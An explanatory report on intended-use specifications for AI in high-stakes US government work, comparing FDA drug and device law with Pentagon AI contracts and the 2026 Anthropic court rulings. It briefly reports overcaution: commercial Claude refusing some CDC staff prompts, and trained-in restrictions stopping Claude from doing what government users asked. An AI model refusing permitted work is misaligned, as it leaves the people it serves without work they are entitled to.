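# Intended-use specifications for AI systems in high-stakes government work

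## Frontier models in government work and the idea of an intended use

An intended-use specification is a written statement of the tasks, users, conditions and limits for which a company offers an AI system, with the evidence for each. The idea comes from medicine. A company that makes a drug or a medical device has to say what the product is for, show that it works for that purpose, and market it for nothing else. US federal law puts no comparable general duty on the companies that sell AI models to government, even when the buyer is an army or an intelligence agency. As of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the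 Department of War.)

Whether the medical approach could carry over depends partly on what governments are buying, and a frontier model is an unusual thing to buy.

### Models and the systems around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and produce text, computer code or actions in reply to a request. Claude, from the US company Anthropic, is one example. The same model can translate a letter, find a fault in a program or compare two contracts. With access to tools such as a browser or a database, it can also carry out a series of steps by itself, which engineers call acting as an agent.

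Developers do not design a frontier model for one job, and no one can list in advance all the jobs it will do. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, neither side disputes that these models can give answers that stray from their developers' goals or carry over mistaken judgments from the training data, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The danger grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

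Users work with a system, which consists of a model plus everything around it: the standing instructions that accompany each request, the files the model can search, the tools it can operate, the interface, and the people who check the output. Evidence about a model does not always hold for a system that uses it. A model that scores well on a test of Arabic translation may do badly in a system that gives it blurred scans, and a weaker model may be good enough where a linguist checks every line.

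In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with partner firms and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The problem was less the model's capability than its settings, which suited the general public but got in the way of public health officials.

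### From provider to operator

Claude is also the best-documented case of how a model comes into government use. US defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's dedicated models for national-security customers. Anthropic, the provider, trained the models and wrote the usage policy, the contract terms that list forbidden uses. But the Pentagon got Claude Gov through partner platforms, and it was those partners that agreed to the usage policy.

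Partners host models, integrate them, or do both. A cloud host runs the model on servers the government has cleared for sensitive data, and an integrator builds it into a system for an agency. Palantir, a US software contractor, is an integrator. Its Maven Smart System combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up choosing and striking targets. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said generative models reached its staff through both a general-use workspace powered by the firm Ask Sage and data platforms such as Maven.

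The agency comes next and decides what the system is for, who may log in and what checks apply. The operator, the analyst or officer who types the request, comes last and decides what to do with the answer.

Each party sees only part of this. The provider knows how the model behaves in tests, including where it fails, but may know very little about how it is used. A safeguard in Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. The operator knows the mission but usually not how the model was tested. An integrator is better placed than either because it sees the model's behaviour and at least some of the customer's work, but it has its own product to sell.

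The chain of hosts, integrators and operators behind Claude is now partly out of use. After a dispute over contract limits, Pentagon officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October 2026, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Replacement models also need hosts, integrators and operators.

The chain can also be much shorter. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. Joint Base San Antonio, a US military installation in Texas, reported at the launch that the site offered Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model that the Pentagon had approved for controlled unclassified information (material that is sensitive but not secret). Users, rather than an integrator, adapt the model to their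 tasks, often by setting up their own agents. A specification of Gemini's intended use on GenAI.mil would therefore have to cover more or less all the work the Pentagon's workforce does.

### Which government work is high-stakes

Government work is high-stakes when a wrong output or wrong use of an AI system could deprive someone of life, liberty, livelihood or legal status, or damage national security. The stakes depend on the task rather than the software, since an officer can use the same login to tidy up a memo and to summarise an intercepted message.

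Anthropic's policy for its Pentagon partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, where a model that drops a "not" from a translated report can mislead everyone who reads the summary. It also allowed offensive cyber operations, where a model might help find and exploit a weakness in an adversary's network, and an error could spread the damage to a hospital or bank that uses the same software.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, part of the 2026 conflict with Iran. The figure does not show how many of the targets were correct, or how much of the work a frontier model did rather than Maven's other software. Targeting support of this kind is different from an autonomous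 weapon, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using a frontier model in such a weapon.

Civilian agencies face the same problem. Each decision is smaller in scale, but experts often check it less. A police officer might have a model draft an incident report from body-camera audio, and a sentence the model invented could reach a prosecutor. A caseworker might ask for a summary of an asylum interview or a disability claim, and the summary might leave out the fact that decides the case. The person affected may never learn that a model was involved. These offices have had a way to get frontier models since at least August 2025, when Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced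 a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches. Six months later, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon has not outlined the range of tasks it gives to these companies' models, and no full list of military uses is public. Most of what outsiders know comes from company statements, court filings and officials' speeches.

### The scale of adoption

In July 2025 the CDAO made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop prototype agents for "a variety of mission areas". (The office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).) The Pentagon later went much further. The War Department's press release of 1 May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, named eight companies, not including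 Anthropic, that would deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

The eight include different kinds of supplier. OpenAI and Google make leading models, while Oracle (2026), in a statement issued the same day, described its own part as deploying AI on classified cloud networks. Reflection had not publicly released any model when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in July about the agreements.

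By 1 May, 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, according to the Pentagon. By late June the total was over 1.6 million (CDAO, 2026). At the end of August the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and of xAI's Grok to the site, and Fortune (2026) reported that 1.7 million people had used it, in a workforce of 3 million. In September a senior official gave the same total and estimated that half a million of those people used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026). The official said that roughly 80,000 Pentagon staff used generative AI before the second Trump administration.

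A day later, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the site had more users in a week than the 1.7 million people who had supposedly ever used it. The two officials cannot have been counting the same thing. The 1.7 million figure is safer because the Pentagon had already published it in August.

Maven has also grown, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its licences for the platform from 1 October. Officials plan to put frontier models on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks and into its special access programmes, where outside scrutiny is hardest.

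All these numbers measure how many people use the tools. Warren complained that the Pentagon's May announcement offered only the quantity of use as evidence of success. Her complaint is fair, because a million logins are compatible with good results, bad results or no effect. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon must make sure its models are "fit for purpose", but Harper's account makes clear that Stanley meant models of the right size for the job, to save on computing costs, which is not what a drug regulator would mean by the phrase.

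### Intended use and its neighbours

An ordinary forehead thermometer can illustrate the medical vocabulary. A regulator might approve its label for measuring body temperature indoors, at the forehead.

The intended use is the purpose for which the maker offers the product. The law judges it by the maker's conduct and its claims, including those on the box, in the manual and in advertisements. A maker that sold the thermometers in bulk to building managers, with a leaflet on screening visitors, would struggle to argue that it intended them only for home use.

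Validation is testing that shows a product does what its stated use requires, with real users in real conditions. For the thermometer, this means checking its readings against an accurate reference while tired parents use it on wriggling toddlers. A technician's readings in a laboratory are useful, but they only show how accurate the thermometer is under easier conditions.

Off-label use means using an approved product for a purpose, patient group or dose that its approved label does not cover. A nurse who points the thermometer at a patient's wrist because bandages cover the forehead is using it off-label. The reading may be accurate, but the approval does not cover it. Off-label promotion is the seller's conduct rather than the nurse's, and it occurs if the maker's sales staff start recommending wrist readings to hospitals.

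Foreseeable misuse is use outside the stated purpose that a maker could reasonably expect. For example, a guard taking temperatures in an outdoor queue in January might get low readings from cold skin and let in a feverish visitor. This use is also off-label, but it counts as foreseeable misuse because the maker should have expected it after the outdoor temperature checks of winter 2020.

An intended-use specification for an AI system might cover first-draft English summaries of Russian and Farsi news articles, written for trained analysts who compare each summary with the original. It might exclude any use to identify individuals. It would report error rates for both languages, measured in tests with such analysts. Most of what the underlying model can do would fall outside this specification.

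A drug label lists the uses that have evidence behind them, whereas a usage policy lists the uses that worry the provider most. Anthropic's policy listed "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", and the customer could use Claude for anything not on the list, whether or not anyone had tested that use. Such a list may be sensible, but it includes no claim about the uses it leaves out.

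### Declaring, validating and enforcing

People who ask whether AI companies should state an intended use are often also asking whether providers should have to validate that use and enforce it. It is possible to accept any one of these three duties and reject the others.

A declaration of intended use is easy to make, but it is useful only if it is specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. "Lawful operational use" cannot be tested because it names no task, user or condition.

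Validation is expensive, and the provider need not do it. An integrator could test the finished system, or the agency could test it with its own staff and classified data. Warren asked the Pentagon how it validates AI-generated targeting information and what internal testing it does to compare models for a particular use, which implies that the government is responsible for much of this work.

Enforcement means keeping the customer within the stated use after delivery, through contract terms, technical blocks or monitoring. The thermometer maker declares and validates an intended use but does not enforce it in people's homes. Anthropic combined these duties differently in its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, citing the model's training and testing, but it had only a contract to enforce them.

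There is serious support for four views on who should decide how governments use frontier models. The first is that providers should declare what their models are for and validate those uses before selling them, much as drug makers do. The second is that providers should be able to forbid a few dangerous uses by contract without proving the model fit for all the others. The third is that an elected government should be free to put a model to any lawful use and should be accountable for the results. The fourth is that legislation and agency rules should set the same limits for every supplier.

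## How drug and device law ties a product to its intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, authorises a product for particular uses rather than for everything it can do. Whether the agency has authority over a product at all often depends on what the seller intends it to be used for. Honey is a food, but when a seller in the 1960s claimed that it would cure all sorts of diseases, a federal court treated it as a drug.

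### Evidence of intent

Two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) define intended use in nearly identical words, 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 21 CFR 801.4 for devices. Both refer to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. The current device text, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, lists three things that can show this intent: those people's expressions, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution.

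"Objective" means that the FDA does not have to accept a maker's account of its own purposes. According to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), the FDA typically determines a new device's intended use from the maker's application, especially the draft label, but considers much wider evidence once the device is on sale.

The FDA needs evidence beyond a seller's own claims because some sellers lie about what their products are for. It gave many examples when it amended both intended-use regulations in the Federal Register (2021). One website offered the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis "for research only", and a jury convicted the seller on every count. Another seller imported a cough-medicine ingredient for people to take recreationally, and five customers died in the four months the company operated. The ingredient was not a controlled substance,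 so prosecutors relied on the statute the FDA enforces, which applied because of the use the seller intended.

A 1992 case about latex gloves is closer to the situation of a company that sells to government. The manufacturer argued that it did not intend the gloves for medical procedures. A federal court in Puerto Rico disagreed, partly because its only customer was the United States, which bought the gloves only for medical use. By the same reasoning, a provider that sold a model to one agency for one known purpose would struggle to argue that the model was general-purpose.

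Some companies told the FDA that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use, since a maker does not control what buyers do. The FDA replied that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed", and that a claims-only test would let sellers escape regulation by making no claims. The agency's argument is stronger, at least for sellers who set out to evade the law.

Other commenters worried that treating design as evidence of intended use would discourage products with several possible uses. The FDA answered with the example of a maker that leaves a function in a device's code but locks it. The FDA might not review that function, but the maker needs any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. This works when functions are separate features. A frontier model's abilities mostly are not separate in this way, so there is no obvious list of things to lock.

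A product's intended use can also change along the supply chain. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a distributor or seller who intends a device for a different use than the maker did must supply labelling for the new use. The nearest equivalent in government AI is the integrator that turns a general model into a targeting or translation tool.

Selling a product for a use the FDA has not authorised can be illegal for lack of that authorisation. It can also make the product "misbranded", because the label may lack adequate directions for that use. Courts have disagreed about how far these rules can restrict a company's truthful speech about off-label uses, but they have generally let the government use speech as evidence of intent.

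### When a maker merely knows

The regulations used to be stricter for manufacturers. The old drug regulation, reproduced in the legal database Casemine, required a manufacturer to provide adequate labelling if it knew that people would use its drug for purposes other than those for which it was offered. Read literally, this rule required a company that learned of off-label prescribing to write a label for a use the FDA had not approved.

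The FDA proposed to delete that sentence in 2015. In January 2017 it issued a different version, which based intended use on "the totality of the evidence", and industry groups petitioned against it. The agency postponed the 2017 version, which never took effect. The version now in force dates from September 2021.

Under that version, the FDA will not find that a firm intends an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its product that way. One commenter asked the agency to delete "solely" because it implied that knowledge could still count alongside other evidence, and the FDA kept the word for that reason. If sales staff repeatedly visit doctors whose patients fall outside the approved group, the visits might not establish a new intended use by themselves, but they could when combined with the firm's knowledge of the unapproved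 use. A firm does not create evidence against itself by sending doctors extra safety warnings about an off-label use.

The protection has two limits that matter for AI. It covers only use by health care providers, and only products already lawfully on the market for at least one medical use.

### Intended use and indications for use

Device lawyers distinguish a device's intended use from its indications for use. The intended use is the device's general purpose, such as measuring body temperature. The indications for use are narrower and specify the disease or condition and the patients, and often the setting or equipment as well. For example, two thermometers can share an intended use while only one has an indication for newborns.

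Commenters asked the FDA to define both terms in the 2021 rule, and it declined. But in the Federal Register notice, the agency treats a use as unapproved when it is missing from a cleared device's indications statement, so in practice that narrower statement limits the uses for which the maker may sell the device.

### From stated use to risk class and evidence

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* divides devices into three classes according to how much control they need. For class I, general controls such as honest labelling give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness. Class II devices also need special controls, requirements the FDA writes for that type of device. Class III devices, including many that sustain life, need premarket approval.

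The FDA judges a device's safety and effectiveness for the users and conditions on its label, so the stated use strongly affects its regulatory class. Software that only stores and displays retinal photographs is not a device under a 2016 law, but software that reads them for signs of disease is a class II device.

| Route to market | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
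| Exempt | Most class I devices and some class II devices | Nothing in advance, though general controls still apply |
| 510(k) | A comparable device, the predicate, is already lawfully on sale | Substantial equivalence: the same intended use, and no technical difference that raises new kinds of safety or effectiveness question |
| De Novo | The device is new, has no predicate and carries low or moderate risk | That general controls, or general and special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the stated use |
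| Premarket approval | Class III | Scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

Intended use matters most in the 510(k) route. A device with a new intended use cannot be substantially equivalent to an older one, even if the hardware is identical, so its maker must go through De Novo or premarket approval instead. The 510(k) route is also the weakest of the three reviews, because it compares the device with an older one and often requires no clinical trial. A buyer who hears that the FDA has "cleared" a device may have learned only that it resembles an older one.

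Drugs have no risk classes. The maker of a new drug has to show substantial evidence of effectiveness, normally from well-controlled trials, for each indication it wants on the label.

### Validation, labelling, incident reports and later changes

FDA quality rules require most device makers to validate their designs on finished devices, in actual or simulated use. Since February 2026 these rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality standard with a similar requirement. Verification is a separate check that the maker built what it specified. A retinal scanner could match its specification and still fail validation because clinic staff cannot take a usable picture with it.

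The label must then give users adequate directions for the intended use, along with the limits and warnings that the evidence shows are needed.

Once a device is on the market, its maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. User error counts as a cause, so the maker must report such harm even if the device worked and a nurse pressed the wrong button. Hospitals have their own reporting duties. A provider in Anthropic's position, with no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model, could report little unless the customer told it what had gone wrong.

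Device software also changes after authorisation, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. Software that learns from data could therefore need a new submission with every retraining. According to *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (Carra, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025), the FDA set out an alternative, the "predetermined change control plan", in January 2021 and published guiding principles in October 2023. Congress wrote such plans into the U.S. Code in December 2022.

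A maker can give the FDA a plan that sets out which changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without seeking authorisation again. Under FDA guidance, the device should stay within its intended use throughout. The law also prevents gradual drift from one device to the next, because only the version from before the planned changes can serve as another device's predicate.

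A plan suits a developer that can describe the next version in advance. Carra and colleagues point out that it is unclear how this would work for large language models, because a new version typically involves larger datasets and a significantly different architecture.

### IDx-DR, from statement to authorisation

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but fewer than half of US patients get eye exams as often as recommended. IDx, a company in Iowa, built IDx-DR to find the disease in primary care offices, which usually have no eye specialist.

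An operator photographs each eye twice and uploads the images to a server. The software then recommends either referring the patient to an eye care professional or screening again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018), without a clinician having to read the images. If the images are too poor, it prompts the operator for new ones.

Under the indications for use in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, health care providers may use the device "to automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy" in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. They may use it only with the Topcon NW400 camera. "More than mild" here means level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, swelling in the central part of the retina, or both.

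Because the statement specified the users, the patients, the camera and the disease, IDx could design a trial around it. The trial enrolled 900 adults at 10 primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye, and they got four hours of training and no more during the study. After each scan, a certified photographer took more detailed images with a different camera. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's answer.

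IDx discussed the pass marks with the FDA beforehand. They were 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without it who test negative.

Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the device found 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It returned a negative result for 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. IDx had recruited some patients with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough people with the disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% after correcting for this.

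The device passed, though not by a wide margin on sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% mark. Another 40 participants had no expert grading, and if the device had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The device missed 25 cases but caught all 16 participants with the most advanced form of the disease.

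An almost identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. A regulator with only that result would have expected the device to miss about 3 cases in 100, but in clinics it missed about 13. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop because their expert readers saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did, novices took the software's pictures, and the trial enrolled patients as they came instead of using a ready-made set of images.

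The FDA warns against using IDx's device to look for glaucoma or any other eye disease, to screen for diabetes itself, or to read images from another camera. Patients should not have the test if they are pregnant, have blurred vision or floaters, or have had laser treatment in the eye, according to Review of Optometry's *Artificial Intelligence Takes On Diabetic Retinopathy*. IDx offered no data on children.

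These exclusions affected patients even within the trial. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the device did not refer six of them. A patient would be mistaken to take a negative result to mean that the whole eye is healthy.

IDx applied through the De Novo pathway on 12 January 2018 because no earlier device did the same job, and the FDA granted the request on 11 April. The FDA put IDx-DR in class II and created a new device type, retinal diagnostic software, with special controls that every later product of that type must meet. These include clinical testing under the expected conditions of use, operator training, a test of whether the training works, and a label that reports the trial results with confidence intervals. The maker must also have a protocol that defines what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

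IDx-DR could now serve as a predicate. In 2022 the FDA cleared a competitor, AEYE-DS, through the 510(k) route based on its own 531-person trial (Innolitics, *AEYE-DS*, 2022).

IDx, by then called Digital Diagnostics, used the same route for its updates. The FDA cleared a new interface in 2021 based on usability and software testing, with no new clinical data, according to Innolitics (2021). A revised algorithm followed in 2022. It was slightly more accurate than the original on both measures but gave a result for 95.2% of patients, down from 96.4%, according to Innolitics (2022).

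### The doctor's freedom to go off-label

These rules don't bind doctors as they bind the company. A physician may use IDx-DR on a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy, although the label excludes such patients. *Practice of medicine* (21 U.S.C. § 396, 2024) bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. The section, which Congress added in 1997, leaves in place the ban on promoting unapproved uses.

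No equivalent section covers drugs, but the FDA has a similar long-standing policy of generally not interfering with a provider's professional judgment about an individual patient. There are exceptions, such as human growth hormone, which federal law forbids anyone to distribute for unauthorised uses. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* explains that the division of labour also has a constitutional side, because the states license doctors and regulate medical practice.

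A dispute over electric shock devices tested how far the law protects medical practice from the FDA. The FDA banned the devices for treating self-injury and aggression but left other uses legal. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, which used them on its residents, challenged the ban as interference with medical practice, and a federal appeals court sided with the centre in 2021. FDLI's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022) analyses the case. Congress amended the U.S. Code the next year, so that a device the FDA has banned for one use no longer counts as legally marketed for that use. The FDA can now stop doctors from using a device for one purpose while leaving it on the market for others.

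A doctor's freedom to use a product outside its intended use depends on a licence, a state board that can revoke it, and a patient whose case the doctor knows. An intelligence analyst who uses a model outside its specification may be just as skilled, but has no patient and usually no licensing board.

### General chatbots that answer medical questions

Carra and colleagues note that intended use determines whether a general-purpose language model is a medical device under US or EU rules. A chatbot does not become one just because people ask it about their symptoms. A company that adapts a general-purpose model for a specific medical purpose may well have made a device. It then faces a problem, because device rules cover the whole development process and the developer of the underlying model probably did not follow them.

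Two recent steps by the FDA fit this approach. In November 2025 it asked its digital health advisers to consider generative AI products that makers offer for mental health care, none of which it had authorised by then. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on clinical decision support, the software that helps professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 law exempts such software from the definition of a device if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that gives the same recommendations to patients, so whether a product is a device can depend on its intended user.

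The difficult cases are products that hint at a medical purpose. In *Do No Harm?* (2026), Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood found 6,233 medical chatbots in OpenAI's store, where anyone can publish a customised version of ChatGPT. They warn that names such as "Instant Diagnosis AI" can suggest diagnostic authority. Between 25% and 30% of the chatbots they tested scored poorly for factual accuracy, but this figure is rough because another language model did the scoring.

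The FDA can treat a product's name as evidence of its intended use. One of its examples from 2021 is a device called "CardioCalm", a name that implies an effect on the heart. The creator of a diagnosis chatbot may therefore have declared an intended use through the chatbot's name without noticing, while OpenAI supplies only the general model.

It is harder to say how much a company's knowledge of the way people use its general chatbot matters. The 2021 protection for makers who merely know of off-label use does not cover products with no authorised medical use, and most chatbots have none. A disclaimer may not help much, since courts have looked past labels such as "not for human consumption" when the circumstances suggested otherwise. The FDA could in principle cite a company's knowledge that customers rely on its chatbot for diagnosis, together with its marketing and design choices, as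 evidence that the chatbot is a device. The agency largely decides for itself whether to bring such a case.

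## Use limits in Pentagon AI contracts and the 2026 court rulings

The FDA limits what a company may sell a retinal scanner for, but the only limits on military use of Claude, apart from the law and the Pentagon's own rules, were in Anthropic's usage policy. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove the last of those limits, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon excluded the company as a "supply chain risk". Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on that decision.

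### The usage policy and the January memorandum

Claude reached defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to the March 2026 court ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's partners was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

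For most of this time, the Pentagon did not treat the two bans as a security problem. The Northern District of California noted that while the bans were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon also helped approve Claude for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025 and gave Anthropic a prototype award a month later.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Pentagon, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

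On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In his AI strategy memorandum, he directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even if the provider thinks the model is too unreliable for it. Hegseth's main reason was that suppliers should not be able to veto military decisions.

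### How the talks failed

From early December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

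The claims about reliability resemble the warnings on a device label. Amodei presented them that way on 15 January, writing that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The claim about outdated law is different because no test of Claude could confirm or refute it. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The Pentagon could reasonably suspect that better test results would not have ended the surveillance ban.

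Michael objected to how exceptions would work. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a 4 December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Michael described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, an officer would have good reason to dislike having to call a supplier in the middle of a mission.

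Another grievance was Michael's claim that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned Claude's use in a real operation. Lin could not tell from the evidence whether the executive doubted Claude's competence or the operation's legality or morality. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection. Michael's own memo described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms.

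Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later counted the inconsistency between these threats against the government, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

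Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

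Michael then completed a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two courts

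Hegseth relied on two statutes that let the Pentagon keep a supplier's information technology out of its systems. Challenges under one of them, a 2018 law, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older statute. On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the newer statute. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

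| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
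| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| What the ruling means for use limits | Openly insisting on them is not sabotage | With restrictions trained into the model, they can support an exclusion |

The difference in wording matters because a company that openly argues about a contract is hard to describe as an adversary but easier to describe as "any person". A court that reads "manipulate" broadly would also not have to find that the company meant any harm.

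### The California ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that law to deal with covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a component. Michael had reasoned that restrictive contract terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and so met the definition. Lin replied that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on terms.

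The government's technical case also failed. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March but dropped it a week later. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new version and tests each one first. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

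The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Section 3252 requires the secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress did not include this explanation. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

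Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She relied on the insults in the official statements and on Michael's memo, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk level. She also noted that nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Anthropic also won its due process claim, because the government gave it no chance to answer the accusations in advance and showed no urgency that would excuse this. The company lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

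The ruling is a considerable victory for Anthropic but a modest one for use limits. It protects a company from punishment for publicly defending its limits, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to accept them. Lin repeatedly acknowledged that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendors and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, so a company that defends its limits may still lose the Pentagon as a customer. Lin did not decide whether Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

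### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. He noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also cited the dispute about the overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

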